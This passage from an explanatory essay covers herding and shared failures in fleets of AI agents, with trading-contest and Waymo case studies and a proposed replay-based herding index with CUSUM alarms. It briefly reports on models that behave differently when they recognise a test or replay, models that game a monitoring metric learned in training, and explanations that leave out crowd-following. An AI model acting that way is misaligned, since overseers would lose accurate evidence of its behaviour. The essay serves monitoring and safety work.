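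The strongest evidence on causes comes from trials before the contest, because the researchers changed the agents' instructions and observed the results. In one trial, the price of a token called DOGPANTS crashed as its elimination approached, and the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Many might have done better to keep the token and collect the compensation. The instructions described the crash before the compensation, and the agents treated the crash as a reason to sell. After the researchers moved the description of the compensation to the start, the share of capital that agents kept invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. The researchers revised the instructions 24 times in about three weeks, so other edits may have contributed, but Barton and colleagues credit this one with the largest change.

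That failure happened mainly because the agents responded in the same way to badly ordered text, although each sale also pushed the price down further for everyone else. Smaller edits also had large effects. The agents mentioned fees in 3% of their explanations when a sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph of the instructions, and in 74% after the researchers moved it to the first paragraph. If agreement jumps across a fleet, the operator should therefore first check whether anyone has edited the shared instructions.

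### A shared list and a shared market

Common response is easier to isolate in the company's next fleet, because its agents could barely influence one another. From June to August 2026, users created between 500 and 599 agents to trade on Hyperliquid, a public cryptocurrency exchange, with about 100 active at a time. Most ran on one Qwen model and traded with simulated money at live prices. Simulated trades don't move real prices, so the agents mostly couldn't see one another's trades.

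The agents converged on the same assets. Every agent saw a list of nine assets, made up of the three that had gained most, the three that had lost most and the three with the most trading. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, 46.5% of new positions were in assets on the list, compared with 8.9% if the agents had picked at random.

The listed assets might have been better choices, so the researchers compared assets just inside the list's cut-off with those just outside it. The third- and fourth-biggest gainers usually behave almost identically in the market, but only the third was guaranteed a place on the list. Agents chose assets just inside the cut-off 1.75 times as often as those just outside it (margin of error 1.49 to 2.06), and the list itself must have caused most of that difference. An index of how similarly the agents traded would have counted the list's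 effect as herding. The operator could test for this effect by showing different lists to different instances.

The agents also favored assets that had risen by more than 0.75% in the past hour. They opened positions in them about two and a half times as often as such assets were available, and on average gained nothing from it over the next four hours. In this fleet, the habit did not harm other agents. If the instances in DX Terminal Pro had the same habit, it would have reinforced itself, because their own purchases raised the prices.

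About 78% of the agents' new positions were bets that a price would rise, compared with about 60% for human traders of similar size on the same exchange. The LSV measure would not detect this tendency because it subtracts the average share of buyers across all assets. Comparing the agents with an outside baseline, here the human traders, reveals it.

The worst losses were concentrated among agents with the same settings. The exchange liquidates, or closes, a borrowed position when losses use up the money behind it, and this happened to 205 of 6,400 positions. Trend-following agents with the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. The high-risk group included 70 agents, so its share of liquidations doesn't come from just one or two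 accounts. An operator could have calculated an index separately for each group of agents with the same settings, since the risk in this group was much higher than in the fleet as a whole.

The researchers also found that treating positions as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same market movements. Since a margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, the 6,400 positions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones (6,400 / 2.5²).

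### What happens when the same decision runs again

The company also replayed real situations from this fleet to compare models. In one version of the test, it gave each model 280 situations, ran each one three times and removed the option of doing nothing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction at least once in 35% of the situations. The two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%.

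These figures limit how often two instances would agree if they received the same input. When all three runs match, every pair agrees, and when they don't, at most one of the three pairs does. Two runs of Fable 5 therefore agreed between 65% and 77% of the time, and two runs of the Qwen models at most about 40%. If an operator switched a fleet from a Qwen model to Fable 5, the ordinary level of agreement could double or more, and an alarm set for the old model would be useless.

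In this test, all the models picked assets about as well as someone choosing at random, and the more consistent model did no better than the others. Consistency still matters for a fleet, because instances that make the same bet win or lose together.

Low consistency also makes isolated replay harder. With models as inconsistent as these Qwen ones, the operator would learn almost nothing from a single replay of one instance. They would have to replay it many times, or replay much of the fleet, and compare how often instances buy with and without their peers' influence. DX Terminal Pro used an older Qwen version that chose among far fewer assets, so its choices may have been more consistent.

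### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Fleets other than trading agents also have useful records. Waymo's self-driving taxis in San Francisco share the same driving software, and many of them got stuck on the evening of 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

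Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator a timeline. The first signals went dark around noon, and the company saw no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and the assistants' answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they appeared to need outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car continued by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

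An outside event led all the cars to follow the same cautious rule, as in the sudden-trigger pattern described earlier, without any car copying another. But the cars still affected one another, because each request made the others wait longer. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If 36 arrive each minute, every car gets a quick answer. If 44 arrive, the queue grows by four a minute, and after 55 minutes 220 cars are waiting and a new request takes five and a half minutes. The number of requests could therefore climb all afternoon with no visible effect and then cause a jam within an hour. A Waymo manager described much the same course of events at a March 2026 city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. The company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

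A herding index would probably have been little use here. The cars followed the same rule at noon as at 5 p.m., so their agreement didn't need to change before the jam. The change was in the load on the assistants. Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which is a better measure. But on this timeline it would have fired at about 5 p.m., when delays were already beginning.

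There appear to have been earlier signs. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, and emergency dispatchers began calling the company's hotline at roughly 3 p.m. One blocked street would have been a weak signal, since the city had recorded six incidents with self-driving cars on the previous Saturday, compared with 42 on the day of the power cut. The power cut was a much clearer warning, and it came hours before the backlog. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so its cars send fewer requests there.

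Incident reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars already on the road still had to finish their trips or find somewhere to park. An alarm for a fleet like this has to come early enough for someone to decide to stop the fleet and for the cars to stop safely.

### Which records exist

Waymo could reconstruct that evening because it had logged the cars' requests and stops. Ren and colleagues surveyed which records researchers keep on AI trading agents and listed ten kinds that a reviewer might need. Studies most often keep the agent's stated reasoning and its time-stamped inputs, which are the easiest to collect. Far fewer have records from outside the agent, such as an exchange's list of trades, or rerun a decision on identical inputs.

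Ren and colleagues want five things recorded so that a single decision can be reconstructed: its inputs, the model's stated reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the exact version of the model, and any human involvement. No study they reviewed records more than three. The stated reasoning is the least reliable of the five. In the test with swapped names, the models' explanations cited market data even though the names were affecting their choices. An instance that followed the crowd could likewise leave that out of its explanation.

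Detecting herding requires comparing agents with each other, so records of single decisions are not enough. None of the reviewed studies records coordination between agents from different firms in a live market. Ren and colleagues also found none that applies the LSV measure, or the correlation between different agents' positions, to live trading by AI agents. The portfolio overlap from DX Terminal Pro is close to a correlation of positions, but it covers only which tokens an account held, not the amounts or the direction of its trades.

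Regulators want evidence of how AI agents might herd in a crisis. Ren and colleagues cite an April 2026 letter in which the Bank of England describes plans to study this with foreign authorities, using simulations. Ren and colleagues suggest that public trading contests could help answer the question, because anyone can check the trades on a blockchain. Many of those contests are too small for this purpose. Alpha Arena, one of their main examples, had six agents, each running on a different model.

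DX Terminal Pro is much better suited to the LSV measure. It had thousands of instances of one model, and the public record links each trade to an account, so analysts can distinguish one agent's repeated trades from agreement among several. The contest allowed only one agent per wallet, though one person could have used several wallets. Anyone with the blockchain data could calculate how one-sided the trading in each token was and subtract what chance would produce. Explaining why it was one-sided would also require the instructions and market data that each instance received. The company stored those for every decision, so it could replay the hour of the FEET rush with the crowd's activity hidden.

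## How a herding index for a fleet could be calculated

DXRG could replay the FEET rush with the crowd's activity hidden to estimate how many instances would have bought the token anyway. An operator who did this routinely could calculate a herding index from the difference between that estimate and the actual number of buyers. The method proposed below combines the LSV measure with isolated replay and an alarm from factory quality control. Nobody appears to have tried it on a deployed fleet.

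Suppose a shop has 200 instances of one model answering customers, and each decides one refund request an hour. They can all read a shared log of recent decisions, so one instance's decision to grant a refund may influence later decisions by others. In one hour, they grant 46% of the requests.

### From refunds to an index

The operator must first choose an action that every instance could have taken. Refunds are suitable because each instance can either grant or refuse them. The index would not work for the programming teams described earlier because their members had different jobs. The operator should record which instance made each decision, and include refunds that an instance tried to grant but a filter blocked.

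The next step is to estimate what each instance would have done alone. The operator reruns every request with the log removed, say ten times, and counts how often the rerun ends in a refund. If instance $i$ grants the refund in three of its ten reruns, its probability $q_i$ is 0.3. The average of these probabilities, $\bar q$, is the share of refunds to expect without peer influence. With $a$ as the share of requests that the instances really granted, the index is

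$$H = |a - \bar q| - AF .$$

As in the LSV measure, $AF$ is the average gap that chance alone would produce. If 200 instances each independently had a 30% chance of granting a refund, the share granting one would differ from 30% by about 2.6 percentage points on average. If replay gives 30%, the index for this hour is 0.46 − 0.30 − 0.026 = 0.134. Without the correction for chance, the operator could not tell how surprising the gap was. The count of sell cascades in DX Terminal Pro has the same problem.

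In another hour, the instances again grant 46% of refund requests, but replay gives 45%. The gap of 0.01 is smaller than the 0.028 expected by chance, so the index is about −0.018. The refund rate is the same in both hours, but only the first hour gives evidence that the instances influenced one another.

The share of refund requests granted can rise without herding if customers start asking about different things. Suppose an instance working alone grants 60% of requests about late deliveries and 10% of all others. If late deliveries go from 40% to 70% of requests, the expected share granted rises from 30% to 45%. An alarm with a fixed baseline of 30% would go off in this case as well as when instances were herding. The LSV measure has the opposite weakness. It would miss a rush to grant refunds that affected every kind of request, because it subtracts the average across all kinds.

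Reliability engineers call this mix of inputs the operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to assess groups of AI agents, estimating a failure rate for each kind of input and weighting it by how often that kind occurs.

The mix of requests also affects the correction for chance, $AF$. In the first hour, treating late deliveries and other requests separately lowers it from 0.026 to 0.022, because the total is more predictable when most of the other requests are almost certain to fail. The operator should therefore calculate $AF$ from the individual probabilities.

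Replaying each of the hour's 200 requests ten times adds 2,000 runs, ten times the fleet's ordinary work. With only one rerun per request, the prediction would be as noisy as the actual decisions, and the average gap due to chance would rise from 0.026 to about 0.037. With ten reruns, it would be 0.027.

A baseline that takes fewer resources is a small group of instances that never see the log. If 20 of the 200 instances handle randomly assigned requests without the log, their decisions show what the fleet would do without peer influence, and they still serve customers. But 20 decisions give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. After a day the group has made 480 decisions and the margin is about 4 points, which would be enough to detect herding that builds slowly but not a sudden rush.

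### The cumulative-sum alarm

An alarm that judged each hour separately would miss a small excess that lasted all day. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output, adds up small excesses until together they cross a threshold:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + H_t - k\right).$$

Here $H_t$ is the index in hour $t$, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the sum $S_t$ passes the threshold. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a negative total that would hide a later problem.

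With an allowance of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.10, the hour with an index of 0.134 adds 0.114 to the sum and sets off the alarm immediately. The hour with an index of −0.018 reduces the sum by 0.038, or to zero if the sum was less than that. If the index stays at 0.05, the sum grows from zero by 0.03 an hour and passes the threshold in the fourth hour, although no single hour would set off the alarm alone.

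With these settings, chance alone would cause a false alarm only once every several months, assuming the hours are independent and the replay is accurate. The second assumption matters more, because the sum also accumulates the replay's errors. If replay always gave a share 5 points too low, perhaps because the rerun instances couldn't see which products were out of stock, the alarm would usually go off within a day even without herding. Keeping separate sums for hours with too many refunds and hours with too few would help, because influence that builds up should push in the same direction for several hours.

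*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for deployed models. The operator reduces each interaction to a score, learns how the score behaves in a reference period, and sets the threshold to keep false alarms rare. Xie suggests scores such as the rate of false statements or refusals, but the herding index would fit the same procedure.

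Setting the threshold is hard. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM alarms to single agents, using records of what each agent wrote, how confident it was and which tools it used. Dubey took the highest value that the cumulative sum reached in each healthy run and set the threshold so that only 5% of those runs would exceed it.

The alarms did not transfer from one model to another. When Dubey calibrated them on a Qwen model and used them on a Llama model doing the same tasks, the alarms went off in 75% of healthy runs and ranked failing runs above healthy ones little more often than chance. After recalibration on the Llama model, a failing run ranked above a healthy one 88.5% of the time. A fleet's baseline would likewise need recalibrating after every model update, when a new shared flaw is most likely.

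The baseline may shift even if the model is stable. Xie cites *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), which warns that fixed baselines can fail when agents learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them. An operator could keep updating the baseline, but herding that grew slowly enough would then become part of it.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that standard methods of setting the threshold also assume that the operator knows how the score varies in normal conditions. It develops an alternative in which the monitor starts with an imaginary £1 and repeatedly bets that behaviour has changed, at odds that would be fair or worse if it had not. If behaviour has not changed, the monitor has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £100, so a large fortune is strong evidence of a change.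 This guarantee needs fewer assumptions about normal behaviour, but the operator still has to define what counts as "no change".

### The blind spot in isolated replay

Replay uses the same weights as the original decision, so it repeats any error that comes from them. Suppose the shop changes its returns policy and the model misreads it. The instances grant 46% of requests when only 30% of customers are entitled to a refund. Each instance makes the same mistake when replayed in isolation, so the replayed refund rate is 45% and the index is −0.018, the same as in the hour when more customers had late deliveries.

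Detecting this error requires a second comparison, with something outside the model. The operator could check a sample of requests against the policy, ask people to decide them, or use a different model. The total gap then splits into two parts:

$$a - c = (a - \bar q) + (\bar q - c),$$

where $c$ is the share of requests that deserved a refund. The gap between the actual decisions and replay measures peer influence, while the gap between replay and the outside check measures the shared flaw. The table gives some possible results, ignoring chance variation.

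| Refunds granted | Isolated replay | Outside check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 30% | 30% | Peers led instances to grant too many refunds |
| 46% | 45% | 30% | The model has a shared flaw |
| 46% | 38% | 30% | Both, with 8 points from each |
| 46% | 45% | 45% | More customers deserved a refund |
| 46% | 30% | 46% | Peers passed on correct information |
| 30% | 45% | 30% | Peer influence hid a shared flaw |

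Peer influence can be useful. If one instance learned that a delivery van had broken down and wrote this in the log, the others would be right to grant more refunds. Replay without the log would leave out a fact they needed, so the herding index would be high even though the fleet was working well. In the last row, peers corrected the model's mistake, perhaps because one instance had posted the right policy. If the operator then removed the log to prevent herding, refunds would rise to 45%.

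Equal totals can also hide mistakes. If the fleet refuses refunds to 20 customers who deserved them and grants refunds to 20 who didn't, the share of requests granted stays the same. The outside check should therefore compare individual decisions as well as totals.

If human reviewers look at 50 randomly chosen requests out of several thousand and find that 30% deserved a refund, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 requests, it is about 3 points. Reviewers could therefore detect a large shared flaw quickly, but because each check takes time, they might need days or weeks to detect a small one.

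A second model would be faster, but it may have the same flaw. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both were instances of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If their failure rates were equal, then when one failed, the other also failed about 95% of the time. Some of these shared failures may have been errors that the first agent passed to the second.

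Replacing one agent with a different model made joint failures significantly less common, both in this arrangement of agents and in two others. Choosing the different models from different companies gave no significant further benefit. This suggests that a different model is worth using for the shop's second comparison, but that which company made it is poor evidence of how independent it is.

Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same faulty evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted search indexes and shared tools as examples. If the shop's database shows the wrong delivery dates, a second model and any reviewers who use it will approve the same undeserved refunds. Some of the checks therefore need an independent source, such as the courier's records.

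### Methods from reliability engineering

Engineers who design backup equipment have long planned for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several components. They often use the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared by the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default method in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

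Suppose three instances each fail on 10% of tasks and a majority vote decides the answer. If their failures are independent, the vote fails on 2.8% of tasks. If half of each instance's failures have a common cause (a beta factor of 0.5), the vote fails on about 5.8%. If all their failures have a common cause, the vote fails on 10%, the same as a single instance.

The factor may be far higher for AI systems than engineers are used to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI reviewers that check other agents' work. Under IEC 61508, the expected values for electronics of diverse design are roughly 0.005 to 0.05, while the paper calculates a value of up to about 0.46 for models from seven companies. At that value, if each reviewer misses 10% of faults, up to 4.6% would escape all the reviewers, however many the operator adds. Three independent reviewers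 would together miss only 0.1%.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested a majority vote between three different models reading the hazard warnings for nine chemicals from saved web pages, with ten attempts at each chemical. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90. The vote failed once in 90, so it protected against the weaker models' errors but was no better than using the best model alone. Nine chemicals are too few to tell confidently whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

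They also calculated how common causes and faults in the voting procedure would affect the vote. Increasing common causes from none to the maximum their method allows raised the upper estimate of the failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. A voting procedure that failed 5% of the time raised it to 10.8%. Common causes made little difference because the calculation limits them to the best model's failure rate, which was very low. Instances of one model have similar failure rates, so common causes would matter much more, as in the example of the three instances.

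The beta factor has a different use from the herding index. It helps an operator estimate how much damage a shared fault could do and decide whether to add a different model, but it doesn't indicate that a failure is about to happen. It also requires a record of past failures, which most fleet operators lack. Nuclear engineers estimate how likely common-cause failures are from a database of such failures at American commercial nuclear plants, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory maintain.

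Bhardwaj and colleagues take a more cautious approach and calculate the lowest reliability that the evidence allows, without assuming that failures are independent. Suppose four agents work in a chain and each succeeds 75% of the time. Their failures could be spread so that one agent fails on every task, so the chain's guaranteed success rate is zero. Data on how often the agents succeed together can rule out this worst case. In one four-stage test, increasing the number of such measurements from ten to fourteen raised the guaranteed success rate from about 25% to 41%. A shop could use this method before deploying a fleet and use the herding index afterwards to detect changes.

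A simpler index, such as the overlap between instances' failures, can mislead because it also depends on how common failures are. Two independent instances that each fail half the time will both fail on a third of the tasks on which at least one fails. If each fails only 5% of the time, the figure is under 3%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found cases where, because of this effect, the condition with weaker dependence had the higher overlap.

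Checking the work directly may be the strongest alternative to a herding index. Dubey compared the CUSUM alarm with a simple program that recalculated each agent's stated total from the data it had received. The program caught 60% of failures and gave no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the CUSUM alarm caught 54% and went off in 17% of healthy runs. In the shop, a program that compared every refund with the order record would catch most undeserved refunds, whether they came from herding or from a shared flaw. A herding index is more useful for decisions that nobody can check quickly, such as approving loans that may take years to default.

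### Practical limits

Some traces of the other instances are hard to remove before a replay. For example, customers might post online that the shop's assistant grants a refund to anyone who mentions a birthday, and other customers might start mentioning birthdays too. The fleet's earlier decisions would then influence its later ones through the customers' messages. A replay would keep those messages and predict the higher refund rate, so the index would stay low. The outside check could catch this.

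The index is also nearly useless for rare failures. If an instance leaks a customer's personal data once in 10,000 requests, a fleet that handles 200 requests an hour will have a leak about once every two days. In most hours there are no leaks, so there is no share to compare with a prediction. A version of CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes, which *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces to Reynolds and Stoumbos, updates the sum after every request instead.

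Suppose the normal failure rate is 1% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 5%. Each failure adds the logarithm of 0.05/0.01, about 1.61, and each success subtracts about 0.04. It therefore takes about 39 successes to cancel one failure, and a few failures close together can set off the alarm.

But this alarm may not detect a smaller rise. If the failure rate doubles to 2%, the sum still tends to fall, because on average the successes subtract more than the failures add. The sum tends to grow only when the rate exceeds about 2.5%. An operator who overestimates the size of the problem could therefore wait a very long time for a warning.

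A more sensitive alarm also raises more false alarms, as the GeomHerd test showed. An hourly index is far too slow to catch failures that build up in seconds, and Nagaraj and Lee recommend preventing those instead.

An instance might also recognise a replay because the log is missing, and behave more carefully than it does with real customers. In *Agents of change*, a speech on AI and financial stability, Breeden (2026) mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Operators can make a replay harder to recognise by replacing the missing log with a plausible log of random decisions, though its contents could then influence the instances too.

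If operators reward a model for a low index during training, it may learn to vary its harmless decisions while its instances still make the same serious mistakes. Keeping the index out of training would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because operators also change instructions and choose new models after looking at the index. Over several rounds, these choices could lower the index without making the fleet safer.

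### Responding to an alarm

Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, a fallback system, human review and suspending a feature. The two comparisons can help the operator choose. Hiding the log may be enough if peers are the cause, but it won't help if the model has misread the policy. In that case, the operator needs to correct the instructions or return to an earlier version of the model.

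When the cause is unclear, the operator can hide the log from half the instances and compare the two halves. With 100 instances in each half, a difference of 16 percentage points would usually be clear within a few hours. Hiding the log would also protect that half of the fleet if the instances were copying their peers. During the test, people could approve the largest refunds.

The operator can also try to repair individual decisions. Dubey returned each flagged agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue. This rescued 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% when the agents just tried again, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. But restarting works best when the original error was partly bad luck, and instances that all misread the same policy would probably misread it again.

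In financial markets, one firm can't see what other firms' agents are doing, so regulators may have to respond. In a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said the Bank was working on simulations to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Its partners in this work were Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks.

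Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also raised other possibilities, such as including public policy goals in the agents' objectives. She did not announce plans for market-wide halts or say what measurement would trigger one.

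The simulations are part of BIS's *Project Logos*, which compares portfolio managers that run on language models with ones that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to vary conditions to see what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated, how stress amplifies the correlation, and which interventions help. An index would need experiments like these, because the researchers can change one cause at a time. If they also release each agent's inputs and decisions, others could calculate the herding index and count its false alarms.

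The project appears to have published no results. BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described it as work in progress on 27 November. The European Central Bank (ECB) has published results from other simulations, in which language models behaved unpredictably. This is a problem because an alarm needs a reliable picture of normal behaviour.

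There may still be time to test such alarms before markets depend on AI agents. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in critical financial functions limited so far. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) nevertheless says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them.

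The main objection to stopping a fleet is that people may depend on it. If the shop pauses all refunds, the 30% of customers who deserve one also have to wait. That is a minor inconvenience, but stopping a fleet that handles payments or hospital referrals could do more harm than the errors that set off the alarm. In a market where AI agents do much of the buying, halting them removes buyers when others may urgently need to sell. Halting the whole market treats everyone equally, but it also stops people and firms whose systems are working properly from raising cash.

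Repairs can also cause disruption. Breeden gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update disrupted many organisations in 2024. An operator who rushes a correction to every instance could replace one shared fault with another. Testing the correction on a few instances first takes time, and meanwhile the rest of the fleet is either making mistakes or not working.

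A backup system would make a halt less disruptive, provided it doesn't share the fleet's flaw. Breeden asks whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems in case of cyber attacks. A fleet could also have a separate backup, such as a different model, a simple set of rules or enough trained staff to handle urgent cases. Operators would need to test it under full load, since a backup that copes with ordinary demand can fall behind in an emergency, as Waymo's assistants did.
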